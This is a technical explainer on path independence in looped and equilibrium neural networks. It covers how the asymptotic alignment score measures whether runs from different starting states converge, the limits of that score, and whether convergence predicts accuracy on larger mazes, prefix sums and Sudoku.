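# Path independence as a diagnostic: does a network reach the same end state from different starting points, and does that predict accuracy on harder inputs?

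## Networks that repeat one step, and what path independence means

Some neural networks compute by repeatedly applying the same learned step to an internal state, a long list of numbers, before reading off an answer. Such a network is path independent on a given input if it reaches the same long-run behaviour from any starting state. Anil, Pokle and colleagues named this property in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (2022). They proposed that it is associated with the ability to solve harder problems than those in the training data by running for longer.

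### The repeated step

An ordinary deep network is a stack of layers, each with its own parameters, and the stack has a fixed height. The networks discussed here have a single learned step f instead, and they update their state by the rule

z(t+1) = f(x, z(t)),

where x is the input and z(t) is the state after t iterations. The step f can be anything from one layer to a block of several transformer layers. Using the same parameters at every iteration is called weight tying, and feeding x in again at every iteration is called input injection. The starting state z(0) is often all zeros or random noise, and the choice is usually arbitrary, as Lai, Bao and colleagues note in *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning* (2026). After the last iteration a readout, a small separate piece of network, turns the state into an answer such as a bit string or a path through a maze. Many different states can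 decode to the same answer, so two runs may agree on the answer while their states differ.

Looped networks run this rule for a set number of steps. The designer picks the number, perhaps 30 in training, and can raise it later without adding a parameter. Equilibrium models have a different target. Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019), in *Deep Equilibrium Models*, asked what a weight-tied stack tends towards as its height grows without limit. They observed that the states tend to settle, each further layer changing less than the one before, and proposed to look for the end point directly, as the state z* that satisfies

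z* = f(x, z*).

The solver is the procedure that searches for z*. It can simply repeat the rule above, or it can be a root-finder such as Broyden's or Anderson's method, which uses earlier steps to estimate where f(x, z) − z is zero and moves z towards that point. Either kind of solver stops when the change in z is small enough or it reaches its step limit.

In practice, both kinds of network take finitely many steps, and the distinction between them is loose. Anil and colleagues also count networks trained by plain iteration and ordinary backpropagation as equilibrium models, as long as the forward pass is meant to reach a fixed point. Developers of looped language models disagree about whether to aim for one. According to *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), some keep the loop count small and do without fixed points, while others shape the fixed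 points in training and run many more loops.

### Where the iteration ends

Anil and colleagues illustrate the idea with two simple systems. The first adds 1 to z at each step, so after t steps the state is z(0) + t. Two runs that start five apart stay five apart, and the final value depends on both the starting value and the number of steps. The second replaces z with (z + 1)/2, which halves the distance to 1 at each step. A run from 9 goes to 5, 3, 2 and 1.5, while a run from −7 goes to −3, −1, 0 and 0.5. Both approach 1. After t steps the state is 1 + (z(0) − 1)/2^t, so the effect of the starting value shrinks toward zero.

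A fixed point is a state that the step leaves unchanged. The second system has a fixed point at 1, and the first has none. The residual, ‖f(x, z) − z‖, measures how much one more iteration would change the state. It halves at each step in the second system and stays at 1 in the first.

An iteration can also cycle through a set of states, called a limit cycle, without settling on any of them. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* that the residual never reaches zero on a cycle of two points, so a solver that stops only when the residual is small will run forever.

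A fixed point or cycle that draws in nearby states is called an attractor. *Equilibrium Reasoners* (Huang, Geng and Kolter, 2026) uses the word for any stable long-run outcome, including a small region that the state enters and does not leave, since a finite run may never reach an exact fixed point. The basin of an attractor is the set of starting states from which the iteration ends there.

A single artificial neuron that feeds back on itself shows how these notions differ. If each step replaces its state z with tanh(2z), the system has three fixed points, at 0 and at roughly 0.96 and −0.96. Every positive start ends at 0.96 and every negative start at −0.96, so these two points are attractors, each with half the line as its basin. The fixed point at 0 is unstable. A state exactly at 0 stays there, but even a tiny change sends it away. Iteration will almost never find this point, but a root-finder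 may, because it searches for any solution of z = tanh(2z), stable or not.

### Path independence and the hypothesis

Anil and colleagues call a computation on an input x path independent if it converges to the same limiting behaviour from every starting state. If such a computation settles, it has one fixed point, and every start leads to it. A limit cycle also qualifies if every start leads to the same cycle. Iterating (z + 1)/2 is path independent. Iterating tanh(2z) also settles from every start, but it is not path independent because different starts can lead to different points. Anil and colleagues avoided the control theory term "global stability" because some authors use it for convergence to a single point and others for convergence from every start, possibly to different points.

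Path independence is a property of a network on a particular input, so the same network may be path independent on one maze and not on another. Researchers call a whole network path independent when it is path independent on most of the inputs they tried. They usually judge this by an average such as the asymptotic alignment (AA) score, which compares the directions of end states reached from different starts.

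According to the Path Independence Hypothesis, among networks that fit their training distribution, those that do so with a path independent function are better able to use more iterations at test time to achieve higher accuracy than those that do so with a path dependent one.

The hypothesis applies only to networks that have fitted their training data. A network that sends every state to the same blank grid is completely path independent, but the hypothesis does not cover it because it has not fitted anything. The hypothesis concerns how accuracy changes when the network runs for more steps than in training, not how accurate it is at the training number of steps. The additional steps can easily leave accuracy unchanged or reduce it. In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) gave the name "overthinking" to the case where a network finds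 good answers but loses them as it keeps running.

Anil and colleagues also claim that, for networks that already do well on the kind of data they trained on, agreement between starting points on one input indicates whether the answer to that input is right. This claim needs its own evidence, because a comparison between networks does not show that agreement can be used to check a single answer.

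### Why weight tying and input injection are needed

Path independence applies only to networks with weight tying, which repeat the same step. A stack of 32 different layers stops after the last one, so it has no long-run behaviour to compare across starting points.

Without input injection, the network receives x only once, as its starting state, and then repeats z(t+1) = f(z(t)). If this iteration ends in the same place from every start, it also ends in the same place for every input, because the input is the start. Anil and colleagues conclude that, constant functions aside, any network without injection that fits its training data must be path dependent. In the toy system, replacing (z + 1)/2 with (z + x)/2 makes the state converge to x from every start, because the starting state's contribution still halves at each step while x is added again.

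Labovich (2026) shows in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* that, for smooth looped networks without input injection, the fixed points form a countable set of isolated points. This holds under a mild assumption and for almost all parameter values, and the set is finite if normalisation keeps the states bounded. Training therefore determines the possible end points, and the input can only affect which one the network reaches. This selection is hard to learn because, near an attracting fixed point, the input's influence on the final state shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, and the training signal shrinks with it. With injection, each input can have its own fixed point, which moves smoothly as the input changes.

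Bansal and colleagues, who call injection "recall", compared networks with and without it. They ran a network on maze B for 50 iterations, then gave the resulting state to a network whose task was maze A. The network solved maze A if it had injection, but solved maze B if it didn't, because the state was then its only source of information. Networks with injection also recovered when the experimenters overwrote the entire state with zeros at iteration 50, after the maze had been solved.

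Designers inject the input in different ways. Bansal and colleagues attach it to the state and let an extra layer merge the two, while Anil and colleagues add it to the activations inside the step. A looped transformer in *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) uses about the simplest form possible: h(0) = 0 and h(t) = B(h(t−1) + e), where e is the embedded input and B is the repeated block. Networks can fit the training data without injection. In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 64 small looped transformers, some with injection and some without, and all reached perfect accuracy on inputs like the training ones.

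### A condition that guarantees it

Weight tying and injection make path independence possible without making it certain. A guarantee comes from the Banach fixed-point theorem. Hold the input x fixed, and suppose there is a constant c below 1 such that

‖f(x, z) − f(x, z′)‖ ≤ c ‖z − z′‖

for every pair of states z and z′. The step is then a contraction. Two runs that start a distance D apart are at most c^t · D apart after t steps, exactly one fixed point exists, and every run converges to it. For a differentiable step, it is enough that the singular values of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the new state with respect to the old one, are at most c everywhere. The system (z + x)/2 meets the condition with c = 1/2.

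Some architectures guarantee this by design, for instance by limiting how far the step can stretch distances, but most of the networks in this literature do not. Anil and colleagues studied unrestricted networks because it is unclear whether enforced contraction reduces what a network can compute. An unrestricted network can have several fixed points for one input, or its state can grow without bound. Such a network can only become path independent through training, and only a test can show whether it has.

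A weaker, local condition is easy to mistake for the global one. If all eigenvalues of the Jacobian *at a fixed point* are smaller than 1 in size, states close to that point return to it. Labovich's analysis relies on this condition, which Labovich acknowledges does not determine the size of the basin. In the tanh example, the slope at 0.96 is only about 0.17, so that fixed point strongly attracts nearby states, but half of all starts still end at −0.96.

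### The test tasks

To test whether extra iterations help, researchers need problems whose difficulty they can adjust. *Datasets for Studying Generalization from Easy to Hard Examples* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) provides a collection of such problems, and two of its tasks recur throughout the work on path independence.

In the prefix-sum task, the input is a string of bits, and each output bit is the parity of the input bits up to and including that position: 0 if the number of ones is even, 1 if it is odd. The string 1011 becomes 1101. Flipping the first input bit flips every output bit, so information has to travel the whole length of the string, and longer strings need more sequential steps. Training uses 10,000 strings of 32 bits. *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021) originally tested strings of up to 48 bits, and Bansal and colleagues later tested strings of up to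 512.

Each maze is an image with black walls, a red square at the start and a green square at the goal. The network must mark the path between the two squares. Training uses 50,000 mazes of 9 by 9. The first tests used mazes of 13 by 13, and later tests used mazes of 59 by 59 and larger. The networks are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters at every position, so a network trained on small mazes can run on large ones unchanged.

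Sudoku became a common test with the newer reasoning networks. Huang, Geng and Kolter used Sudoku-Extreme, which has 1,000 training puzzles, expanded to about a million by augmentation, and 422,786 puzzles held out for evaluation. Every grid is 9 by 9, so difficulty doesn't depend on size. Puzzles are rated by how much backtracking a conventional solver needs. These ratings imperfectly predict which puzzles the trained network solves, since it solved some extremely difficult ones and failed on some easier ones. For mazes, Huang, Geng and Kolter built Maze-Unique, a set of 30 by 30 grids that each have exactly one shortest path. Mazes in an older set often had several shortest paths, but only one counted as correct.

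Solving bigger mazes of the same kind after training on small ones is upward generalisation, because the bigger mazes are harder instances. Inputs can also be unfamiliar in ways other than size. The standard mazes have no loops and always start in a dead end. Knutson and colleagues varied both features separately from size, using starts that open in several directions and mazes with more than one route to the goal. A 9 by 9 maze with an open start is no bigger than the training mazes, but none of those had an open start. The hypothesis is about using additional iterations, and it gives no particular reason to expect them to help with such a maze. Some tests fall between these two cases. Anil and colleagues also trained classifiers on lightly blurred digits and tested them on heavily blurred ones, and they acknowledge that the need for more computation is less clear in image classification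 than in mazes or prefix sums.

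## How path independence is measured on one input

Path independence is a claim about every starting state, but a practical test can only run the network from some of them, for a limited number of steps, and compare the end states. Anil and colleagues did this with the asymptotic alignment (AA) score, which Zhang and colleagues reused in 2026 as a baseline for their own predictors. The score is easy to compute, but it depends on which starting states the tester tries, how long the runs last, and what counts as agreement between two states.

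### The AA score

Write E(x, s) for the end state that the solver reaches on input x from the starting state s. The procedure works on a batch of inputs:

1. Solve each input from the start used in training, usually all zeros. This gives every input a reference end state E(x, 0).
2. Solve each input again, starting from the reference end state of a *different* input in the batch.
3. For each input, take the cosine of the angle between its two end states, cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

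If input x borrows its starts from K other inputs x₁, …, x_K, its score is

AA(x) = (1/K) Σₖ cos( E(x, 0), E(x, E(xₖ, 0)) ).

A cosine of 1 means the two end states point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. A network's score is the mean cosine over its inputs. The paper's appendix calls the same quantity the Fixed Point Alignment score.

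An end state from a different input is a demanding starting point. It is typical of the states the network ends up in, and it encodes the answer to the wrong problem. To score well, the network has to discard that answer and return to its answer for the current input.

With one borrowed start per input, the test takes two forward passes and doesn't require knowing the correct answers. For their main comparisons between networks, Anil and colleagues used 10 starting states per input. Each additional start requires another solve, so ten restarts plus the reference run take about eleven times as much compute as a single answer. The solves are also long. On prefix sums, Anil and colleagues ran each network on 1,500 strings for 512 iterations of Anderson's method, 16 times the depth of their deepest network in training.

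The runs need to be long because the AA score is meant to compare long-run behaviour, and the state after a short run may still depend on where it started. Some shallow prefix-sum networks scored low at their training depth because they had not converged, but scored high when Anil and colleagues ran them for longer. A low score after a short run therefore doesn't show that the network has several end states.

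The score also depends on the solver as well as the network, since a root-finder can stop at a fixed point that plain iteration would miss. Anil and colleagues list this among the limitations of their work. They noticed that networks trained with Broyden's method had difficulty reaching fixed points when run with plain iteration at test time, and they called for a more systematic study of how solvers affect the score.

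### A worked example

The single neuron from the previous section becomes a network with an input if each step replaces z with tanh(2z + x). For inputs between about −0.53 and 0.53, it has two attractors, one positive and one negative. For inputs outside that range it has only one. Take a batch of two inputs, 0.2 and −1, and swap their end states:

| Input | End state from zero | Borrowed start | End state after the swap | Cosine |
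|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.973 | −0.995 | −0.930 | −1 |
| −1 | −0.995 | 0.973 | −0.995 | +1 |

The network is path independent on −1, where it returned exactly to its old end state, and path dependent on 0.2, where it went to the opposite attractor. This difference is visible only in the separate scores, because the batch average is 0. In a large network, an average of 0 might suggest that the end states are unrelated.

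The result for 0.2 also depends on its partner in the batch. The input +1 settles at 0.995, and if 0.2 had started from that state, it would have returned to 0.973 and scored +1. An unstable fixed point near −0.203 separates the two basins for 0.2, and only starts above it pass the test. About 42% of starts drawn from standard Gaussian noise would fall below it, so the expected score would be 0.16. The same network on the same input can therefore score −1, +1, or 0.16 on average, depending on where the starts come from. Two AA scores are comparable only if the testers drew their starts in the same way.

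Averaging over more starts makes the score less erratic but can hide a failure. If nine restarts return to the reference state and the tenth ends at the opposite state, the mean cosine is still 0.8. Path independence requires agreement from every start, so the lowest of the ten cosines is better evidence about a single input than their mean.

### Searching for a bad start

Borrowed states might miss starts that lead to a different end state, so Anil and colleagues also searched for such starts directly. They used L-BFGS, an optimiser that follows the gradient and estimates curvature from recent steps, to adjust the starting state so that the resulting end state pointed as far as possible from the original one. The search could make up to 50 updates per input and move the start any distance, and they repeated it from several initial points. They ran it on two networks per task, using 500 examples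 of 13 by 13 mazes or 64-bit prefix sums, both larger than the training problems.

| Network | AA score | Accuracy | AA score under attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes, path dependent | 0.32 | 87.12% | 0.09 | 0% |
| Mazes, path independent | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Prefix sums, path dependent | 0.62 | 66.66% | 0.18 | 0% |
| Prefix sums, path independent | 0.99 | 100% | 0.99 | 100% |

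The path dependent maze network solved most of its mazes from the usual start, but the attack found starts from which it solved none. A network with a low AA score can therefore still be accurate from the usual start. Anil and colleagues concluded that the score is a reliable measure of path independence because the attack succeeded on both low-scoring networks and failed on both high-scoring ones.

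The evidence is stronger for the low-scoring networks, because finding a start that leads to a different end state directly disproves path independence. The attack may have failed on the high-scoring networks only because the optimiser had almost no gradient to follow. Anil and colleagues stopped the path dependent networks after 11 or 12 iterations, where their accuracy was highest, but let the path independent ones run for up to 500. After a dozen iterations, the start can still have a large effect on the state, which gives the optimiser a usable gradient. After hundreds of iterations in a network that converges, a small change to the start makes almost no difference to the end state, so the gradient is close to zero whether or not another attractor exists.

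In the tanh network with input 0.2, for example, each step near 0.973 shrinks a small difference to about 11% of its size, so ten steps shrink it to less than a billionth. A gradient search that began there would barely move, even though every start below −0.203 leads to the other attractor. The published pseudocode begins the search at an end state. If the network has converged, the cosine there is already at its maximum of 1 and its gradient is zero. Repeating the search from other points helps, but mostly as extra random starts would. This argument follows from the mathematics of the method and does not show that the two high-scoring networks had hidden attractors. It does mean that their perfect scores under attack add less evidence to the ordinary AA score than they appear to in the table.

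### Derivatives as an alternative

Anil and colleagues wanted a measure that took little compute, allowed comparisons between separately trained networks, and covered more than the immediate surroundings of one state. They considered using optimised starts as a measure in their own right but rejected them because running a separate optimisation for every input takes too much compute. Their text also describes the method as a local check, although their summary table lists its coverage as global. The vanishing gradient is a good reason to accept the text's description.

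Another candidate was the Jacobian of the end state with respect to the start, the matrix of derivatives ∂E(x, s)/∂s. If its entries shrink towards zero as the solver runs longer, small changes to the start no longer affect the end state. Labovich makes the corresponding theoretical argument for looped transformers. By the chain rule, the derivative of a late state with respect to the first is a product with one factor per step, and this product shrinks towards zero near a stable fixed point.

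Like the eigenvalue condition at a fixed point, this test is only local. On input 0.2, the tanh network would pass it from starts of both 0 and −0.995, although they lead to different attractors. The Jacobian can only show that the start lies near the border of a basin or that the run has not yet settled.

Anil and colleagues also saw no efficient way to estimate the Jacobian, which has ten billion entries for a state with 100,000. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (Krishna, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gets around part of this problem. It studied two small recurrent Sudoku solvers with states of about that size, and calculated the largest factor by which one step can stretch a small disturbance, without building the matrix. The method uses automatic differentiation to multiply a trial vector repeatedly by the Jacobian and its transpose, until the vector lines up with the most stretched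 direction. In principle, the same method could be applied to a whole run instead of a single step, though it would take much more computation.

Krishna and colleagues' results also suggest that the Jacobian of one step is an unreliable shortcut. At every one of the 750 states they probed, a step stretched small disturbances in at least one direction. After 512 steps, the largest stretch was still about 27-fold on puzzles that the attention-based solver had solved, even though its state was hardly moving. When they disturbed solved states in the most expanding direction and let the network continue, the disturbance died out within 16 steps in the attention-based solver but lasted longer in the other solver.

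Suppose the state is a pair of numbers and each step turns (a, b) into (10b, 0). One step can enlarge a disturbance tenfold, but the next turns (10b, 0) into (0, 0), so every run ends at zero after two steps. This system is perfectly path independent even though its one-step Jacobian has a gain of 10. Path independence depends on whether later steps absorb a disturbance, which the gain of a single step doesn't measure.

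### Why a measure without units

Anil and colleagues rejected Euclidean distance, the most obvious way to compare two end states, because it depends on the scale of the states. Suppose the end states of network M2 point in the same directions as those of network M1 but are twice as long. The two networks behave alike, but M2 would look less path independent because every distance between its end states is twice as large. Such differences in scale are common in practice. Weight regularisation changes the length of the states, and so does the penalty on large fixed points that developers sometimes add to help convergence.

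Anil and colleagues raised the same objection to the Jacobian, but it is weaker there. The Jacobian is the derivative of the end state with respect to the starting state. Both are states of the same network, and if a change of scale stretches both by the same factor, the Jacobian stays the same. It grows only if the end states become longer while the starting states do not.

The cosine avoids the problem because it ignores length. To check that their results did not depend on this formula, Anil and colleagues also tried the Gaussian, Laplacian and inverse multiquadratic kernels. Each converts r, the distance between the two end states after both are scaled to length 1, into a similarity that falls from 1 towards 0 as r grows. The Gaussian kernel is exp(−(εr)²). With ε = 5000, the value they used, it drops to one half when r is only about 0.00017. They found the same strong relation between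 path independence and accuracy even with such strict measures.

That is reassuring about small differences in angle, but not about differences in length. For vectors of length 1, r² = 2(1 − cos), so all three functions are the cosine on a different scale, and none can detect a difference that leaves the cosine unchanged. A distance divided by the length of the reference state, ‖a − b‖/‖a‖, would also be unitless and would detect differences in length.

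### What a cosine misses

Two end states that point in the same direction get a perfect score even if their lengths differ. The difference in length doesn't affect the answer if the network normalises the state before reading it out, but otherwise the two states may decode to different answers. The score can also be close to perfect when neither run has settled. For example, if a linear step expands the state along one line and shrinks it in all other directions, most starting states grow without limit along that line. Two runs that grow the same way along it can have a cosine close to 1. Checking the residual would expose this case.

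The cosine also depends on where the zero of the state space lies. Suppose we add 3 to every state of the tanh network and adjust the step so that the network computes exactly what it did before. On input 0.2, the two attractors move from 0.973 and −0.930 to 3.973 and 2.070. Both are now positive, so their cosine is +1 and the score no longer detects the path dependence. Large networks can have a milder version of this problem. If all their states share a large constant component, every pair of end states will look similar, including pairs from different inputs. Comparing end states across different inputs would give a baseline. If unrelated inputs have end states with a cosine of 0.94, an AA score of 0.95 is little evidence of path independence.

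A small difference between end states can change the answer. Suppose a prefix-sum network is working on 512 bits and each bit has an equal share of the state. If two end states point in opposite directions at one bit and are identical everywhere else, their cosine is 510/512, or 0.996, which would round to 1.00 in the table above. Yet the two runs may give different answers, and if only fully correct strings count, at least one of those answers is wrong. A single local disagreement affects the cosine less as the problem gets larger, which is a drawback because the measure is mainly used on problems larger than those in training.

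Many small differences between end states don't change the decoded answer, and *Equilibrium Reasoners* gives a condition for identifying them. Suppose the end state is a fixed point where, at every output position, the chosen label's score exceeds its closest rival's by at least a margin γ, and these score gaps change by at most G per unit of distance in the state space. Then every state within γ/G of the fixed point decodes to the same answer. Huang and colleagues use this to bound the residual. If the step is a contraction with constant L within the basin, a state with residual r lies within r/(1 − L) of the fixed point, so any state in the basin with a residual below (1 − L)γ/G decodes to the same answer. They state the result for fixed points that decode to the correct answer, but the same reasoning applies to wrong answers.

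L and G are hard to determine for a real network. Comparing the decoded answers directly is much simpler and takes almost no extra computation once the runs are complete. This comparison also misses some differences, because two distinct attractors can decode to the same answer. It may be enough for a tester who only cares about the answer, but finding out whether the end state still depends on the starting point requires comparing the states as well. A related measure from 2026, used by Huang and colleagues, compares accuracy over 128 restarts with the accuracy of a single run, so it requires the correct answers.

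### Two runs on the same cycle

The definition of path independence allows limit cycles, but the AA score compares one state from each run. Two runs can reach the same cycle but stop at different points on it.

The update z → −tanh(2z) flips the sign of z at each step, and every start except 0 ends up alternating between about 0.96 and −0.96. After 100 steps, a run from 0.5 is near 0.96 and a run from −0.5 is near −0.96. Their cosine similarity is −1, the worst possible score, although both runs have reached the same cycle. One extra step in just one of the runs would change the score to +1.

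How much this matters depends on the size of the cycle relative to its distance from zero. Suppose that the cycle is a circle of radius ρ, that its centre is a vector c at right angles to the plane of the circle, and that the two runs are an angle φ apart. The cosine is then

(‖c‖² + ρ² cos φ) / (‖c‖² + ρ²).

If ρ is a tenth of ‖c‖, the score never falls below 0.98. If the circle is centred on zero, the score is cos φ and can take any value from −1 to 1. The cycles that Anil and colleagues saw in maze networks were small, with steps of at most 1.5% of the state's length, so a phase difference could change the networks' scores only slightly.

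For larger cycles, a tester could compare the last state of one run with each of the last several states of the other and keep the best match. Knutson and colleagues instead study the shape of all the states that a run visits. They use tools from topology to count the separate pieces and loops in this cloud of points, where a loop is a sign of a limit cycle. These counts don't depend on the phase of the run. But two different cycles can have the same shape, so showing that two runs share an attractor still requires comparing where their loops lie.

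### Why no finite set of starts is enough

Suppose a second basin contains a share p of the starts that a tester draws from. The chance that K independent starts all miss it is (1 − p)^K. Ten starts miss a basin with a 5% share about 60% of the time, and one with a 1% share about 90% of the time. Finding the 1% basin with 95% probability takes around 300 starts. These shares depend on the distribution the tester has chosen, so if no start from that distribution leads to a basin, p is 0 and drawing more starts will not find it.

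The state space is also far too large to cover systematically. To map how long a network takes to settle, Lai and colleagues ran it 40,000 times on a single problem, using a 200 by 200 grid of starting states. The grid lies in a flat two-dimensional slice of a space that, for one of their Sudoku networks, has nearly 50,000 dimensions per latent state. They used many randomly oriented slices, which is a sensible way to sample but still leaves almost all of the space unsampled.

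Their maps show that on hard problems, two almost identical starts can need very different numbers of steps to reach the same solution. The slower runs spend a long time near saddle points, which are fixed points that attract states from some directions and repel them in others. A test with a fixed number of steps can therefore stop too early and find disagreement between runs that would have ended together. It can also mistakenly find agreement if it stops while two runs are near the same saddle. Their cosine is then close to 1 and their residuals are small, since a saddle is itself a fixed point, but the runs may later leave it for different attractors. Repeating the test with many more steps partly guards against both errors.

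Anil and colleagues acknowledge that none of the measures they considered can verify that a network is path independent from every starting point. If two settled runs end in different attractors, that proves the network is path dependent on that input. But any number of agreeing runs only makes path independence more plausible. Certainty requires proving a property of the step itself, such as the contraction condition.

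## Why forgetting the starting point might go with correct answers

The argument for the Path Independence Hypothesis is that harder problems need more iterations than the training problems did, and a network can use those extra iterations if its end state depends on neither its start nor its stopping time. A network that relies on a particular start or number of steps drifts away from its answer when it runs past its training depth. Anil and colleagues present this as an intuition that motivates their experiments and do not try to prove it. Each step holds only in some cases, and even if all of them hold, the end state may still be wrong.

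### Do harder problems need more iterations?

On some tasks, harder inputs need more iterations than the network ran in training. Labovich trained looped transformers on prefix sums and let each position attend only to a window of five positions. Information can therefore move at most four positions per iteration, but the last output bit of a 512-bit string depends on an input bit 511 positions away. The network needs at least 128 iterations for such a string, whatever it has learned, and it never ran for more than 30 in training.

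The connection is weaker when difficulty doesn't depend on size. A chess puzzle that is harder for people doesn't necessarily need more repetitions of a learned step. Labovich trained networks to find the best next move in puzzles from the website Lichess rated below 1600, then tested them on puzzles rated 1600 to 2000. The best looped network solved 41.3% of the harder puzzles after 500 iterations, compared with 40.5% for an ordinary transformer with 15 different layers.

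Even when a problem needs more iterations, they may not be enough. *Beyond the Training Horizon* reports that a looped transformer, run for the best number of passes at each length, reached 97% accuracy on 11-hop walks, 41% on 19-hop walks and 3% on 29-hop walks. On the 19-hop walks, accuracy peaked at 15 passes and fell to 23% at 30. For a second architecture, the paper traces much of the failure to the state at the token that ends the prompt. That state became less usable as prompts grew longer, and more passes cannot help if it is already damaged.

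### Converging on an answer or passing through it

Anil and colleagues compare gradient descent on a convex function with a weather simulation. Gradient descent repeatedly moves downhill towards the function's minimum. It is path independent, and one can run it for longer on harder problems. A weather simulation is path dependent, and running it for longer doesn't improve the forecast for a given day.

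For the first case, suppose the function is a quadratic bowl whose steepest direction curves κ times as sharply as its flattest. With the best fixed step size, each step multiplies the error by at most (κ − 1)/(κ + 1). Cutting the error a thousandfold takes up to 35 steps when κ is 10 and up to 346 on the harder problem, where κ is 100.

Convexity does not guarantee path independence. For example, z₁² is a convex function of z₁ and z₂, but gradient descent on it never changes z₂, so the end state keeps the starting value of z₂. Strict convexity rules this out because a strictly convex function has at most one minimum.

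In the weather simulation, the starting state holds today's measurements. After three simulated days the state is a forecast for the third day, and after four it is a forecast for the fourth. The simulation must keep the influence of its starting state, because its information comes from there. A network with input injection receives the problem again at every step, so it can lose the influence of its starting state and still have the information it needs.

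A trained network could work in either way. Suppose the task is simply to output the number x, and every training run starts from 0 and lasts 30 iterations. Two possible steps are

z → z + x/30 and z → (z + x)/2.

After 30 iterations, the first reaches exactly x and the second is within about a billionth of it, so both fit the training data. After 60 iterations, the first has reached 2x, while the second is still at x. If they start from 5 instead of 0, the first gives x + 5 after 30 iterations and the second still gives x. Ordinary training does not distinguish them, because every training run starts from 0 and stops after 30 iterations.

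The first step works only because the run stops at the right moment. A larger network could do the same by keeping a counter in its state. Bansal and colleagues designed a training method to discourage such counting. It runs the network for a random number of iterations, treats the resulting state as a new start, and trains the network to give the right answer after a random number of further iterations. This penalises the step z + x/30, which is right only at iteration 30. The method also exposes the network to many starting states.

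The starting point and the stopping time are related because any state along a run can serve as the start of another run. If every start leads to the same fixed point, so does the state at the step where training would have stopped the network. Errors along the way have no lasting effect, because the states they produce also lead to that fixed point. A network that ends in a limit cycle is a partial exception, since its answer can still depend on the stopping time if states on the cycle decode differently.

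However, a network can use extra iterations safely without being path independent. For example, when the tanh network from the earlier sections starts from 0 on input 0.2, it settles at 0.973 and stays there however long it runs, even though other starts lead to −0.930. Safe use of extra iterations only requires the usual start to lie in the basin of a correct attractor. Path independence is a stronger condition, which also prevents an unfamiliar input from sending the run into a different basin. This is a reason to expect path independence to correlate with accuracy, but it doesn't guarantee that it will.

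### The missing premise

If a network settles on the same fixed point from every starting point, its end state is a function g(x) of the input x alone. The answer is correct if g(x) decodes to the right output. Path independence does not restrict which function g is, so the answer can still be wrong.

A construction in Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Expressive Power of Implicit Models*, makes this plain. Take any function F and any number η between 0 and 1, and define the step

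f(x, z) = (1 − η)z + ηF(x).

Each iteration multiplies the distance to F(x) by 1 − η, so every start leads to F(x). Suppose F gives the correct prefix sums for strings of up to 32 bits and all zeros for longer strings. This network fits its training data and is path independent on every input, yet it is wrong on almost every long string. The hypothesis therefore can't be true of all possible networks, so it has to be a claim about the ones that training tends to produce.

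One reason to expect training to produce better ones is that some problems have solutions that can be checked locally. In the prefix-sum task, each output bit must equal the previous output bit plus the current input bit, modulo 2. A step could enforce this directly:

zᵢ(t+1) = zᵢ₋₁(t) + xᵢ (mod 2), with z₀ = 0.

After one iteration, the first bit is correct whatever the starting point. After two, the second bit is also correct, because it was computed from a correct first bit, and after n iterations all n bits are correct. The rule is therefore path independent, and its only fixed point is the right answer at every length. A convolutional network that learned this rule from 32-bit strings would also solve 512-bit strings if it ran for more iterations.

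Anil and colleagues similarly write that path independent networks only have to "learn where to stop", while other networks must learn an entire computation. In the example, the stopping condition is simple even though reaching it takes many steps. This explanation holds only if training found a rule whose fixed points are also right on larger problems, and agreement between starting points doesn't show that it did. A rule learned from mazes without loops, for example, could have a unique but wrong fixed point in a maze with loops.

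### When a small residual implies a correct answer

Huang and colleagues derive a condition under which convergence implies correctness. Their derivation shows where correctness enters the argument, and its conclusion appeared earlier in this report as a test of whether two states decode to the same answer.

Suppose the basin contains a fixed point z*, and within the basin the step shrinks distances by at least a factor L below 1. Let z be the current state, d its distance from z*, and r its residual. Going from z to z* by way of f(x, z) cannot be shorter than going directly, so

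d ≤ ‖z − f(x, z)‖ + ‖f(x, z) − z*‖.

The first term is r. Since z* = f(x, z*), the second is the distance between two states after one step, which is at most Ld. Therefore d ≤ r + Ld, which rearranges to

d ≤ r/(1 − L).

Next, suppose that z* decodes to the correct answer with the margin γ defined earlier, and that the score gaps change by at most G per unit of distance. Every gap at z is then at least γ − Gd, which is positive when d is less than γ/G. The answer at z is therefore correct whenever

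r < (1 − L)γ/G.

Suppose γ = 2 and G = 4, so that any state within 0.5 of the fixed point decodes correctly. If L is 0.9, a residual below 0.05 guarantees correct decoding. If L is 0.99, the residual has to be below 0.005 for the same guarantee. The residual also shrinks more slowly when L is 0.99. Starting from a residual of 10, the bound guarantees a small enough value after 51 iterations when L is 0.9, but only after 757 when L is 0.99. A residual of 0.01 would be sufficient in the first case but not in the second, so one threshold cannot be relied on for all inputs.

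Some of these premises can be examined without labels. Measuring the residual takes one more iteration, and the gap between the highest score and the runner-up can be read from the output. L and G don't depend on labels either, but they have to hold throughout a region of the state space, which sampling cannot establish. L may not be below 1 in the ordinary distance, as with the Sudoku solvers that Krishna and colleagues studied. The derivation might still work with another measure of distance, because a step contracts in some norm near the fixed point if all the eigenvalues of its Jacobian there are smaller than 1 in size. The residual and G would then have to be measured in that norm, which is hard to find for a large network.

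The premise that z* decodes to the correct answer is different, because checking it requires the label or an independent way to verify the answer. A completed Sudoku grid, for example, can be checked against the rules, but then the residual is not needed to judge it. Suppose a positive state is the right answer for the tanh network on input 0.2. The fixed point at −0.930 also attracts nearby states, and a run that ends there has a tiny residual and a clear margin for the wrong label. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a low residual near such a point shows only that the run has converged.

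If a network is path independent, it has only one attractor for a given input, so a tester doesn't have to work out which attractor a run reached but still has to know whether it is correct.

### Stability in looped transformers

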